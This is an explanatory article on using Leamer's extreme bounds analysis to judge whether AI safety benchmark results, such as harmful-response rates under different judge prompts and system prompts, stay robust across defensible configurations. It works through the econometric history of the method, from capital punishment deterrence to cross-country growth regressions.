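# Extreme bounds tests for AI safety benchmark findings: when a result counts as robust and which configurations to test

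## What a safety benchmark measures and why its findings can be fragile

An extreme bounds test checks whether a statistical finding holds under every reasonable way of producing it. The idea comes from economics, where Edward Leamer argued in 1983 that published results often depended on choices the reader never saw. The same test can be applied to the benchmarks AI developers use to measure how safely their models behave. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of requests, most of them harmful, plus a procedure for scoring a model's response to each one. The result is usually a single number, the harmful-response rate, which is the share of responses that the scorer labels harmful. Developers cite this rate as evidence that a new model is safer than the last one, and researchers cite it as evidence that a defense works.

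A safety benchmark score depends on the model and on a series of choices by whoever ran the test, most of which had a reasonable alternative.

### From one request to a headline rate

The first choice in building a safety benchmark is which requests to include. One might be to write a text message that looks as if it came from the recipient's bank and requests a password. HarmBench, a public benchmark, has 400 requests in seven categories, but many studies use fewer. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the sources of noise at each stage of such tests, found that the common sets hold only 100 to 500 prompts and that some studies cut them to 50 or even 40, often with little explanation of how they chose the prompts.

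The software then puts the request in the format the model expects. It may also add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions to the model, before the request. Beyer and colleagues ran the same automated attack on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, under six setups that a careful researcher might have used. The attack succeeded 71 to 85 percent of the time in the five setups with a system prompt and 47 percent of the time in the one without. System prompts can also make a model safer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, safety instructions in the system prompt of the company's chat service improved the model's handling of harmful requests, and Anthropic had reported the same of Claude Opus 5 in July.

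When a language model answers, it produces a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the sampling settings determine how the software picks among them. In most research on jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training), the software always picks the most likely piece. Beyer and colleagues object that deployed chatbots sample more randomly, so a model that refuses in the test may still comply some of the time in use. If the model works as an agent, the evaluator also has to choose a scaffold, the software around the model that splits tasks, calls tools or adds a critic.

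Suppose the model writes the message but leaves a blank where the link should go and adds a warning about fraud. Another language model, the judge, labels this response harmful or safe according to its own prompt. The label will probably be "harmful" if that prompt defines harm as any usable part of what the user asked for, but it could easily be "safe" if the prompt defines harm as a response someone could act on as it stands. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found that changing only the wording of the judge's prompt could move a model's harmful-response rate by as much as 24.2 percentage points. The choice of judge model also matters. When Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million responses, the measured success of particular attacks differed by up to 25 percent.

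Before calculating a rate, the evaluator also has to decide how to combine multiple responses to the same item. If the evaluator drew five responses to the bank request and the judge called one of them harmful, the item is a failure under an any-failure rule, a pass under a majority rule and a fifth of a failure under an average. The evaluator then adds up the items. Sixty failures among 400 items give a harmful-response rate of 15 percent, which goes in the table.

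A configuration is one complete set of these choices: items, prompt format, sampling settings, scaffold, judge model, judge prompt and scoring threshold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls much the same thing an "evaluation protocol" in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Two options for each of the seven choices already make 128 configurations, and a headline score usually comes from only one of them.

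### Why more items do not settle the matter

Statisticians have a standard tool for one part of the problem. The 400 items stand in for a much larger supply of harmful requests that the evaluator could have used, and a different 400 would have given a slightly different rate. That is sampling error. For a rate *p* measured on *n* items, its typical size is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

which is the standard error. With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 400 it comes to about 1.8 percentage points. Roughly twice that is the usual 95 percent margin, so the evaluator reports 15 percent, give or take 3.5. Smaller sets give wider margins. Beyer and colleagues work through a test with 150 prompts and 75 successful attacks, where the 95 percent interval runs from 41.7 to 58.3 percent.

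Now let a colleague take the same 400 responses and score them with another judge prompt, just as sensible on its face, and get 30 percent. The model is the same and so are its responses, yet the new figure lies far outside the margin around the old one. If the two rates stay where they are as the benchmark grows, the intervals look like this:

| Items | 95% interval, first judge prompt | 95% interval, second judge prompt |
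|---|---|---|
| 400 | 11.5 to 18.5% | 25.5 to 34.5% |
| 1,600 | 13.3 to 16.7% | 27.8 to 32.2% |
| 40,000 | 14.7 to 15.3% | 29.6 to 30.4% |

Two ways of running the same benchmark can give results that contradict each other, even with a hundred times as many items. The larger sample makes each result very precise and nearly eliminates sampling error, but it doesn't remove configuration uncertainty, which is the spread in results that comes from defensible choices about how to run and score the test.

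Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, puts the difference into a formula. Without the terms for interactions, repeated runs and temperature, the variance of a benchmark score (its standard error squared) is roughly

*a*/*N* + *b*/*V* + *c*/*M*

Here *N* is the number of items, *V* the number of prompt wordings and *M* the number of judge models, while *a*, *b* and *c* measure how much scores differ from item to item, wording to wording and judge to judge. A benchmark with one wording and one judge has *V* = *M* = 1, so adding items shrinks only the first term. To continue the invented example, suppose that rates under different judge prompts have a standard deviation of 7 points, and ignore differences between judge models. With 400 items the full standard error is √(1.8² + 7²), or about 7.2 points. With 40,000 items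 it is still 7.0. Averaging over four wordings with the original 400 items reduces it to 3.9.

In Messing's data, the usual standard errors left out more than half of the uncertainty. They were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones in two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology. In the safety application, three judge models scored 141 responses from four models. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, while prompt wording alone accounted for less than half a percent.

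That seems to conflict with Zhang's 24-point swing from wording. The two studies used different benchmarks and judges, and about 94 percent of the ratings in Messing's data were "safe," which may have left little room for wording to change them. Wording also explained more of the variance in combination with particular judges (12.4 percent) than it did on average. It seems wise to assume that nobody can predict which choice will matter for a given benchmark.

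Using the same judge to score two models cancels the judge's errors only if they affect both models equally, and a judge can be strict with one model and lenient with the other. The International Network advises evaluators to hold scoring criteria and graders constant across models, which is good practice but does not correct for this difference. Beyer and colleagues found that the disagreement between their two judges varied by model, reaching 24 percent, even though all four models in that comparison derived from the same base model.

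### Regression in plain words

Economists ran into the same trouble with a different instrument. A regression is an equation, fitted to data, that estimates how an outcome moves with one or more other quantities. To study what schooling does for pay, an economist might take a few thousand workers and fit

pay = *a* + *b* × years of schooling + *c* × parents' income + leftover

choosing *a*, *b* and *c* so that the leftovers are as small as possible overall. The number *b* is a coefficient. It gives the difference in pay that goes with one more year of school among people whose parents earned the same. Parents' income is in the equation as a control variable. Children of richer parents tend to stay in school longer, and they may also earn more for other reasons, so an equation without that control would credit schooling with some of the parents' influence. In invented numbers, a year of school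 might appear to add 8 percent to pay without the control and 5 percent with it.

Like the benchmark rate, the coefficient has a standard error, which is the typical amount the estimate would shift if the economist drew another sample of the same size. A coefficient of 5 with a standard error of 1 has a 95 percent margin of about 2 either way. Zero lies outside that margin, so economists call the coefficient statistically significant.

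Reasonable economists will disagree about which controls belong in the equation. Schooling raises pay partly by getting people into better occupations, so controlling for occupation removes some of the effect under study, even though occupation looks like an obvious control. Each list of variables is a specification, and each specification yields its own *b*. The standard error accounts for chance in the sample but takes the specification as given.

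### How far the parallel goes

A benchmark's harmful-response rate depends on its configuration, much as a regression coefficient depends on its specification. In both cases, a defensible choice can move the result by more than its reported margin of error, and an analyst who tries several options and publishes the most favorable result can mislead readers without writing anything false. Some studies face both problems, because social scientists now use language models to label the data for their regressions. Messing cites work by Baumann and colleagues in which a malicious analyst could have reversed the sign of 68 percent of statistically significant effects by choosing which model and prompt to use for the labeling. Researchers are also beginning to use regression to analyze benchmark results. NIST, the US standards institute, has applied regression models to the scores of 22 language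 models to quantify the uncertainty in those scores.

An economist who studies wages or wars can often only reanalyze historical data, so when results disagree, economists must argue about which controls to trust. A benchmark evaluator can usually rerun the experiment with the same model and requests, changing one setting, and can often find out which choice caused the disagreement. If the evaluator kept the responses, scoring them with another judge costs very little.

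Safety benchmarks can often be rerun, but not always. Some automated attacks need hundreds of thousands of passes through the model for every prompt, so a full rerun takes a lot of compute. Commercial models also change after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that its comparison figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the values at launch.

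### What rests on these scores

Few benchmarks come with any test of this kind. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 percent use a binary pass/fail rate as their main or only metric, typically as a point estimate with no confidence interval. About 94 percent acknowledge uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer, and few try repeated runs or varied prompts. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their exact counts as indicative, but an error of a few percentage points would hardly change the pattern.

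Developers publish such scores as evidence. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap of 32.5 points can persist despite considerable disagreement between judges, but smaller gaps are less robust. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 mishandled harmful requests made in a single message somewhat more often than the company's other recent models did, and another judge prompt might erase or reverse a difference of that size. OpenAI cautions that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores directly with those in earlier system cards.

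Fragile findings matter more because of regulation. The International Network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluations that are sound in themselves, carry over to real-world conditions and give the same result when repeated. Anthropic has a compliance framework that covers both that code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. There is still little official advice on how to meet such standards. The International Network deals mainly with capability tests and leaves out refusal testing, tests of a model's behavioral tendencies, and the interpretation of results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which presented a draft guide for comment in January 2026, acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge."

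An evaluator who wants to defend a safety finding therefore has to decide, with little official guidance, when the finding counts as robust and how to justify which configurations it must hold in.

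## How extreme bounds analysis works

Edward Leamer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, criticized how economists chose their models in a public lecture in Toronto in January 1982. Textbooks of the time told economists to settle on the variables, the form of the equation and the distribution of the errors before looking at the data. In the printed version of the lecture, *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (Leamer, 1983), he wrote that economists instead sat at a computer terminal, fitted many models, "perhaps thousands," and reported the one or several they found pleasing.

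Leamer accepted that many of these economists meant well, but he objected that the search deprives the published statistics of their meaning. Readers can take a standard error at face value only if the economist committed to that regression in advance. If an economist tries 20 unrelated variables, none of which has any effect, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5 percent significance test is about 64 percent. If the economist publishes only that one, readers see a significant coefficient and have no way of learning about the other 19. Real specifications overlap, so the exact odds will differ, but the search still makes a significant result by chance more likely. Economists knew this about each other, and Leamer wrote that "hardly anyone takes anyone else's data analyses seriously."

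Even an honest researcher can choose specifications arbitrarily. Leamer admitted that he only sometimes controlled for a given variable and sometimes dropped the data from the 1950s. He wondered whether his choices depended on what he had eaten for breakfast.

Leamer proposed reporting how a conclusion changes with the assumptions, an approach he summed up as "The mapping is the message." Many papers already had a table showing the main coefficient with a variable or two added or removed. Leamer thought this was a sound habit but that it covered far too few of the assumptions someone might reasonably hold, because a few columns represent only a tiny fraction of them. He wanted to name a whole set of assumptions and report on all of it. If every assumption in the set led to essentially the same conclusion, he would say so. If some led to radically different conclusions, he would suspend judgment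 or work harder to narrow the set. He called a conclusion fragile if minor changes in assumptions could reverse it.

Two people who disagree about the right model can still agree on the mapping. In the schooling example from the previous section, one economist thinks parents' income belongs in the equation and another does not, but both can accept that a year of school adds 5 percent to pay with that control and 8 percent without it. Deciding which assumptions to cover is still a matter of opinion. Leamer advised economists to anticipate their readers' opinions as well as recommend their own. He thought they spent too much effort convincing themselves and therefore failed to convince anyone else.

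### Sampling variance and misspecification variance

Leamer compares the working economist to a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost and concludes that bird droppings raise yields. Another farmer has the same data and credits the shade. If birds roost above every shady plot, observing more such plots can't show which farmer is right.

The algebra behind this is short. Suppose that the yield of a plot depends on fertilizer and on light,

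yield = *α* + *β* × fertilizer + *γ* × light + leftover

and that nobody measured the light. If light tends to increase by *r* for each extra unit of fertilizer, a regression of yield on fertilizer alone does not estimate *β*. It estimates

*β* + *γr*

where *γr* is the bias. The data on yields and fertilizer reveal only the sum. If the estimate is 10, fertilizer may be responsible for all 10, or for 4 with light responsible for the other 6, and both accounts fit the data equally well.

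An economist who suspects a bias but has no idea of its direction has no reason to move the estimate away from 10. The uncertainty around it should grow, though, and Leamer wrote the total as

*S* + *M*

*S* is the sampling variance, the square of the ordinary standard error. *M* is the misspecification variance, which expresses how large the bias might be. (In Messing's formula in the previous section, *M* was the number of judge models.) A larger sample reduces *S* but not *M*.

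Leamer illustrated this with a coin. A room full of volunteers measures its width with rulers, and the average is 1.325 millimeters with a standard error of 0.013. The organizer could bring in three more rooms of volunteers, which would quadruple the sample and halve the standard error. He called that silly, because by then the rulers are the main source of error, and the organizer should buy a micrometer. As an invented example, suppose the rulers introduce a shared error of about 0.05 millimeters. The full uncertainty is then √(0.013² + 0.05²), or 0.052 millimeters, and the three extra rooms reduce it only to 0.050.

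The organizer cannot work out that 0.05 from the volunteers' measurements, however many there are, because they all used rulers and a shared error does not show up in the spread of their answers. Leamer made the same point about regression when he wrote, "One must decide independent of the data how good the nonexperiment is." The data contain no information about the size of the bias, so *M* has to come from judgment.

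Data of a different kind can still reduce *M*. If two studies have unrelated biases of similar size, averaging their results halves *M*. Leamer thought Milton Friedman's work on household spending was the best example of an economist assembling such evidence, and he had trouble thinking of others.

A properly randomized experiment should have an *M* of zero, since chance alone decides which plots get fertilizer. Leamer doubted that anyone had ever run one. He imagined a technician who assigns fertilizer using "random" numbers from a calculator that overheats in the sun and produces large numbers there. The technician takes large numbers to mean no fertilizer, so only the shaded plots get any. Leamer admitted the story was fanciful, but anyone who thinks it possible has to set *M* slightly above zero. He concluded that experiments and natural data differ only in degree.

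Until a second judge scores the responses, a benchmark evaluator can't tell how another judge would have labeled them, no matter how many labels the first judge has produced.

### The procedure, from focus coefficient to verdict

Few economists could put a number on *M*. In extreme bounds analysis, they instead list the variables they would be willing to leave out, which is easier. The definitions here follow Ericsson's *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper that criticizes the method but describes it compactly.

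1. Choose the focus coefficient, the one number on which the finding depends. In the schooling example it is the coefficient on years of schooling.
2. Sort the explanatory variables into free and doubtful ones. A variable is free if the economist believes, before seeing the data, that its coefficient differs from zero. It is doubtful if the economist believes that its coefficient is zero. The free variables stay in every regression.
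3. Estimate the focus coefficient under every permitted treatment of the doubtful variables.
4. Take the lowest and the highest of these estimates, which are the extreme bounds.
5. Call the finding fragile if the range between the bounds includes zero, and robust if it does not.

Zero is the dividing line because most regression findings are about direction, such as that schooling raises pay or that executions reduce murders. A finding about size needs a different line. For example, the claim that a year of school adds at least 4 percent to pay fails if the lowest estimate is 3 percent.

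On the simplest reading of step 3, each doubtful variable is either in the equation or out of it. Hlavac's *ExtremeBounds* (2016) presents a software package that works this way. Ten doubtful variables require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regressions. By convention, economists allow at most three doubtful variables in any one equation, which reduces the number to 176. The package also adds a margin for sampling error to each estimate before finding the extremes, which Leamer did not do in 1983. Hlavac lists applications to economic growth, political repression, gun laws and Olympic medal counts.

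The include-or-exclude version is also the closest to what a benchmark evaluator can do, since a given judge prompt is either used or not. The procedure can also cover more than the choice of variables. *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science*, published in The Loop, combined extreme bounds with the multiverse approach, in which researchers run an analysis under many combinations of reasonable choices. It varied five dimensions of the models together, because changing one decision at a time can miss the joint effect of several.

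### Why the bounds cover all linear combinations

For regressions, the include-or-exclude version has a flaw. Suppose that the schooling study has two doubtful variables, the father's income and the mother's income. Another economist with the same survey might record the same information as the parents' total income and the gap between them. Nothing has been lost or added, since anyone can recover one pair from the other. In invented numbers, the percentage that a year of school adds to pay might look like this:

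| Kept from the first pair | Estimate | Kept from the second pair | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.0 | Neither | 8.0 |
| Father's income only | 5.5 | Total only | 4.3 |
| Mother's income only | 6.0 | Gap only | 8.7 |
| Both | 5.0 | Both | 5.0 |

The first economist reports bounds of 5.0 to 8.0 and the second reports 4.3 to 8.7. They used the same facts about the same people, and they agree on what is doubtful. Their bounds differ because of how the data were entered in the spreadsheet.

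*Reporting the Fragility of Regression Estimates* (Leamer and Leonard, 1983) addressed this problem by calculating the bounds over all linear combinations of the doubtful variables. A linear combination is a weighted sum, such as the father's income plus the mother's, or twice one minus the other. The total and the gap are both linear combinations of the two incomes, so the two economists would now search the same set and find the same extremes. Leamer's later encyclopedia entry, *Extreme Bounds Analysis* (2018), describes the method as finding how extreme the estimates can be if the analyst allows any linear homogeneous restrictions on the chosen coefficients. Such a restriction requires a weighted sum of the coefficients to be zero. Leaving out the mother's income requires her coefficient to be zero, while using only the parents' total requires the father's coefficient minus the mother's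 to be zero.

There are infinitely many linear combinations, but nobody has to run infinitely many regressions. The economist Trevor Breusch showed in 1990 that the bounds follow from just two, one with all the doubtful variables and one with none of them. In the form that Ericsson gives, with simpler symbols, the bounds are

(*b*₁ + *b*₀)/2 ± ½ √( [ *s*₁² − (*v*₁/*v*₀) × *s*₀² ] × *q* × *F* )

The subscript 1 marks the regression with all the doubtful variables in and the subscript 0 the regression with all of them out. The symbols are:

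- *b*₁ and *b*₀, the two estimates of the focus coefficient
- *s*₁ and *s*₀, their standard errors
- *v*₁ and *v*₀, the estimated variances of the leftovers in the two regressions
- *q*, the number of doubtful variables
- *F*, the F-statistic for dropping all the doubtful variables at once, which measures how much worse the equation fits without them, per variable and relative to the noise

The first part is the midpoint between the two estimates, and the second is how far the bounds extend on either side of it. In the schooling example, let *b*₁ = 5 with a standard error of 1, and *b*₀ = 8 with a standard error of 0.8. With about 1,000 workers, *F* = 25 and *q* = 2, the ratio *v*₁/*v*₀ is about 0.95. The bracket is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.64, or 0.392. Multiplying by 2 × 25 gives 19.6, whose square root is about 4.4, and half of that is 2.2. The bounds are therefore 6.5 ± 2.2, or 4.3 to 8.7. The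 second economist's list happened to come very close to both extremes.

The formula also shows when a finding will hold up well. The bounds are narrow if dropping the doubtful variables barely worsens the fit, because *F* is then small. They are also narrow if the doubtful variables are only weakly correlated with the focus variable. The bracket is then close to zero, because including the doubtful variables hardly changes the precision of the estimate once the economist adjusts for the change in noise.

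With a single doubtful variable, the bounds are the two estimates with and without it. Ericsson shows that the distance between them is the product of three quantities: the correlation between the focus variable and the doubtful one, the doubtful variable's own coefficient, and a factor for their relative scales. Adding a control that strongly affects pay but is uncorrelated with schooling therefore doesn't change the schooling coefficient. Neither does adding one that is closely correlated with schooling but has a coefficient of zero in the full equation.

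Because the search covers all linear combinations, the extremes may come from a mixture of variables that no economist would propose, or from an equation that fits the data badly. Leamer and Leonard themselves suggested that analysts could leave out estimates from equations that fit too poorly.

### Capital punishment and five sets of beliefs

Leamer tried the method on a question that people already argued about, whether executions deter murder. The data came from a study by one of his students, Walter McManus, and covered 44 American states in 1950, of which 35 had carried out executions and nine had not. The outcome was each state's murder rate. The explanatory variables fell into three groups:

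- **Punishment:** the chance that a murder led to a conviction, the chance that a conviction led to an execution, the median time that released murderers had served, and an indicator for whether the state had executed anyone
- **Economic:** median family income, the share of families with less than half of that income, the unemployment rate and the share of people in the labor force
- **Social:** the percentages of residents who were nonwhite, aged 15 to 24, urban and male, the percentage of families with both husband and wife present, and an indicator for southern states

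A regression with all of these variables produced an estimate of −13.22 murders per execution, with a standard error of 7.2, so each additional execution appeared to prevent about 13 murders. The estimate is 1.8 times its standard error, a little short of conventional significance. Leamer wanted to know whether the result would hold with a different list of variables.

He invented five researchers with different beliefs about why people kill. Each belief is a prior, meaning an opinion held before seeing the data, and implies its own list of doubtful variables. The right winger expects punishment to matter and doubts everything else. The rational maximizer thinks that murderers respond to incentives, and therefore also expects the economic variables to matter. The eye-for-an-eye researcher is sure only that the chance of execution matters. The bleeding heart blames poverty and doubts that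 punishment has any effect. The fifth sees murder as a crime of passion and doubts only the punishment variables.

| Prior | Always kept | Doubtful | Lowest | Highest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | Economic, social | −22.56 | −0.86 | Robust |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment, economic | Social | −15.91 | −10.24 | Robust |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Chance of execution | Nearly everything else | −28.66 | 1.91 | Fragile |
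| Bleeding heart | Economic | Punishment, social | −25.59 | 12.37 | Fragile |
| Crime of passion | Economic, social | Punishment | −17.32 | 4.10 | Fragile |

Leamer ran each prior twice, once with the indicator for states that carry out executions free and once with it doubtful. For the eye-for-an-eye prior, his text and table differ slightly because the table also keeps the chance of conviction.

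The right winger's estimates range from 22.56 murders prevented per execution down to 0.86, depending on which permitted mixture of the economic and social variables is used. No linear treatment of those variables can push the estimate outside that range, so the right winger can truthfully report that the deterrent effect is not fragile. The bleeding heart, using the same 44 states, can also truthfully report that the data are compatible with 12 additional murders per execution. Leamer suggested that executions might have a brutalizing effect on society.

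All five researchers permit the full regression, so −13.22 lies inside every range. They disagree only about which other regressions to permit. Adding a variable to the doubtful list can widen the bounds or leave them unchanged, but it cannot narrow them, because every regression permitted before is still permitted. The rational maximizer doubts only the social variables and gets a range less than 6 murders wide. The right winger also doubts the economic variables, and the range grows to almost 22.

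Comparing rows also helps locate the source of the fragility. As long as the punishment and economic variables both stay in, no treatment of the social variables changes the conclusion. When the punishment variables are in doubt, the social variables matter a good deal. The crime-of-passion researcher keeps them and gets a range about 21 murders wide, while the bleeding heart doubts them too and gets a range of about 38. The right winger and the eye-for-an-eye researcher differ only over the time that murderers served and, going by Leamer's text, the chance of conviction. Doubting these one or two additional variables moves the upper bound from −0.86 to 1.91 and turns a robust finding into a fragile one. The right winger's finding was only narrowly robust, since a margin of 0.86 is small next to a standard error of 7.2 and the bounds in the table don't allow for sampling error.

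The other two fragile verdicts deserve less weight. The bleeding heart and the crime-of-passion researcher both treat the chance of execution as a doubtful variable, so one of the regressions they permit leaves it out, which sets the effect of executions to zero. Their ranges therefore had to include zero regardless of the data from the 44 states, and neither could have produced a verdict of robust. Ericsson cites a 1985 paper by McAleer and colleagues for the general point that the verdict is sensitive to whether the focus variable counts as free or doubtful. These two rows still show how far the estimate can move past zero.

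A finding that all five researchers would accept would have to cover the table's full range, from −28.66 to 12.37. Leamer himself came away feeling that any inference from these data about deterrence was "too fragile to be believed." He thought that one could credibly narrow the assumptions, but doubted that a credibly wide set would ever produce a sharp answer. He had also left out the possibility that states adopted the death penalty because they had many murders.

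States have differed in their use of executions since the Supreme Court allowed them again in 1976, which gave researchers much more data. But Cohen-Cole, Durlauf and colleagues found in *Model Uncertainty and the Deterrent Effect of Capital Punishment* that researchers still had not reached a consensus on the size of any deterrent effect. They thought a key reason was that studies used different models and theory gave little basis for choosing between them.

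The same thing can happen with a safety benchmark. A developer who insists on one judge prompt and varies only the sampling settings is like the rational maximizer, who treats few choices as doubtful and so will probably get narrow bounds. A critic who also doubts the judge prompt will get wider bounds from the same model. Both may have done the calculation correctly, so calling a result "robust" tells readers little unless they know which choices the analyst was willing to vary.

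A field can limit such disputes by agreeing on a standard list. *S values* (Leamer, 2015) moved in that direction by proposing conventional measures of how sturdy a coefficient's sign is, based on a standard prior that does not depend on the subject of the study. But Leamer had warned in 1983 that a convention can control the researcher's whims "at the cost of relevance," because the standard assumptions may be ones that nobody in the argument holds.

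## The objection that the test is too strict

Growth economics soon provided a test of Leamer's pessimism. By the mid-1990s, economists had about 60 candidate explanations for why some countries grow faster than others, from school enrollment to military coups, each statistically significant in at least one regression. Theory did little to shorten the list. Almost every growth theory includes a country's "level of technology," and Sala-i-Martin (1997) noted in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions* that a good theorist could make almost any variable part of it.

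Ross Levine and David Renelt applied an extreme bounds test to this literature in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions* (1992). Four variables stayed in every regression: a country's initial income, its investment rate, its secondary-school enrollment and its population growth. Levine and Renelt then added the variable under test and up to three more from the pool, in every possible combination. If *b* is the estimate from one regression and *s* is its standard error, their bounds were

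lower bound = the lowest value of *b* − 2*s*

upper bound = the highest value of *b* + 2*s*

Very few variables passed. Some economists concluded that growth regressions could teach them nothing. Others began to suspect the test.

### The bounds have errors of their own

McAleer and Veall objected in 1989 that Leamer's bounds are estimates, so another sample would give different ones. According to Ericsson, they used the bootstrap, which recalculates a result on many artificial samples drawn from the original data, and found that the standard errors of the bounds could be large.

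A formula that Magee derived in 1990 gives those standard errors from the same two regressions as the bounds. In the invented schooling example, where the bounds were 4.3 and 8.7, the standard errors are about 1.0 and 0.8. Extending the range by two standard errors on each side gives 2.4 to 10.4, which still excludes zero. Leamer's right winger had an upper bound of −0.86, so the result would not have counted as robust if that bound's standard error had been above 0.43.

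Levine and Renelt's two standard errors correct a real omission, but they also make the test easier to fail. A variable fails Leamer's version only if some regression produces an estimate with the opposite sign, whereas one imprecise estimate is enough to fail theirs. For example, a regression with *b* = 1 and *s* = 0.6 gives a range from −0.2 to 2.2, which puts the bounds on both sides of zero even though the regression contains no evidence of a negative effect. To pass, a variable has to be significant, with the same sign, in every regression. The choice of two standard errors is also a convention, and a different number would change the result for some variables.

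### One regression out of 30,856

Sala-i-Martin reran the exercise on a larger scale. He kept three variables in every regression (income, life expectancy and primary-school enrollment, all measured in 1960) and tested 59 others. Each of the 59 went into a regression with every possible trio of the remaining 58, which makes

58! / (3! × 55!) = 30,856

regressions per variable, or about 1.8 million in all. A second round, with the investment rate always included, roughly doubled the total.

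In the first round, 58 of the 59 variables failed the extreme bounds test. The exception was the share of a country's population that is Confucian, which Sala-i-Martin thought was little more than a marker for the fast-growing economies of East Asia. Investment in equipment was significant in 99.97 percent of its 30,856 regressions, but the other nine or so were enough to make it fail. Initial income, which he tested in the same way, failed even though it was significant in all but 7 of 32,509 regressions. The test gave both variables the same label as a country's land area, which was significant in 0.02 percent of its regressions.

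Few variables survive because a single insignificant or reversed estimate among thousands of regressions is enough to fail one. If each regression had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing such an estimate, and the regressions were independent, a variable would still have about a 95 percent chance of failing at least one of 30,856. Real regressions share most of their variables and all of their data, so the true chance of failing is lower, but adding more regressions can never help a variable pass. Sala-i-Martin stopped where he did largely because of his computer, which could run about 2,000 regressions a minute. Using no fixed variables and six controls at a time would have taken about four years.

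Some of the vetoes also come from regressions that nobody would defend. His pool included average years of primary, secondary and higher schooling, and also average years of schooling overall, which is presumably their sum. A regression that contains all four can barely separate their effects, which is probably why the bounds for primary schooling run from −3.5 to 8.0. Taken literally, these bounds mean that an extra year of primary school might lower a country's annual growth by 350 percentage points or raise it by 800. His average estimate for the same variable was less than a tenth of a percentage point.

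Variables can pass the test, though. In *Robust correlates of county-level growth in the United States*, Higgins, Young and Levy (2010) tested 11 variables on 3,058 counties, with more than 9,000 regressions for each, and found 7 to be robust. A sample that large makes estimates more precise, so fewer of them have the wrong sign by chance. But they also dropped every statistically insignificant estimate before looking for the extremes, because they thought keeping them would be unreasonably demanding. Under their rule a variable fails only if it has significant estimates in both directions, which is a much easier standard than Levine and Renelt's. It's hard to say how many of the seven would have passed the original test.

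A few unusual countries may also be responsible for some of the failures. Sturm and de Haan (2000), in *No Need to Run Millions of Regressions*, took Sala-i-Martin's data, fitted a line to the majority of countries and removed those more than 2.5 robust standard errors from it. The number of variables that were significant in more than 95 percent of regressions rose from 3 to 13. They report that other cutoffs gave much the same result.

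### Sala-i-Martin's alternative

Sala-i-Martin was "tempted to reject the test" after 58 of 59 variables failed it. He proposed looking at the whole distribution of estimates and giving each variable a level of confidence instead of a yes or no. Hlavac quotes a passage from the published article in which he compares a variable with 95 percent of its distribution above zero to one with 52 percent. Both would fail an extreme bounds test, but most people would have more faith in the first.

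His measure is called CDF(0), after the cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of a distribution that lies below a given point. For each regression *j*, take a normal curve centered on the estimate, with the standard error as its width, and find the share *p*ⱼ of the curve that lies above zero. Then average these shares over all the regressions:

CDF(0) = Σ *w*ⱼ *p*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ = *L*ⱼ / Σ *L*ᵢ

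An answer below 0.5 is subtracted from 1, so that the result always refers to the larger side. *L*ⱼ is the likelihood, a measure of how well regression *j* fits the data. Sala-i-Martin wanted to give more weight to regressions that were more likely to be true, and he used fit as a guide to that.

Suppose three regressions give estimates of 2, 1 and −0.5, each with a standard error of 1. The extreme bounds are −2.5 and 4, so the finding is fragile. The shares of their distributions above zero are 0.98, 0.84 and 0.31, and with equal weights CDF(0) is 0.71. If the first regression fits so well that it gets 98 percent of the weight and the others get 1 percent each, CDF(0) rises to 0.97, although none of the estimates has changed.

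Sala-i-Martin set the threshold at 0.95, and 21 of the 59 variables met it. Some accounts give 22, including Sturm and de Haan's, which cites both the working paper and the published article (retitled *I Just Ran Two Million Regressions*). The extra variable is probably the indicator for former Spanish colonies. It scores 0.938 by the formula above and 0.978 by a second version, which averages the estimates and their variances, then assumes a single normal distribution.

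The threshold matters more than that one variable. CDF(0) covers only one side of zero, so 0.95 corresponds to a two-sided significance test at the 10 percent level. The more common 5 percent test would require 0.975, and only 17 variables reach that. The choice of fixed variables matters too. Including the investment rate in every regression, as Levine and Renelt did, reduces the number of variables above 0.95 from 21 to 16.

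### When one model takes all the weight

The likelihood weights are the weakest part of the proposal, and Sala-i-Martin said so himself. A regression can fit well for a bad reason, for example because it includes a variable that growth affects, such as investment. One or two regressions of this kind may take nearly all the weight. He therefore also reported an unweighted average, and for some variables the two are far apart:

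| Variable | Extreme bounds | Significant in | CDF(0), weighted | CDF(0), unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment investment | −0.040 to 0.527 | 99.97% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Primary exports | −0.045 to 0.017 | 93.59% | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Financial development (liquid liabilities) | −0.034 to 0.080 | 69.32% | 0.735 | 0.962 |
| Share of mining in GDP | −0.165 to 0.136 | 17.18% | 0.994 | 0.729 |
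| Revolutions and coups | −0.038 to 0.036 | 2.81% | 0.995 | 0.696 |
| Land area | −0.003 to 0.004 | 0.02% | 0.532 | 0.539 |

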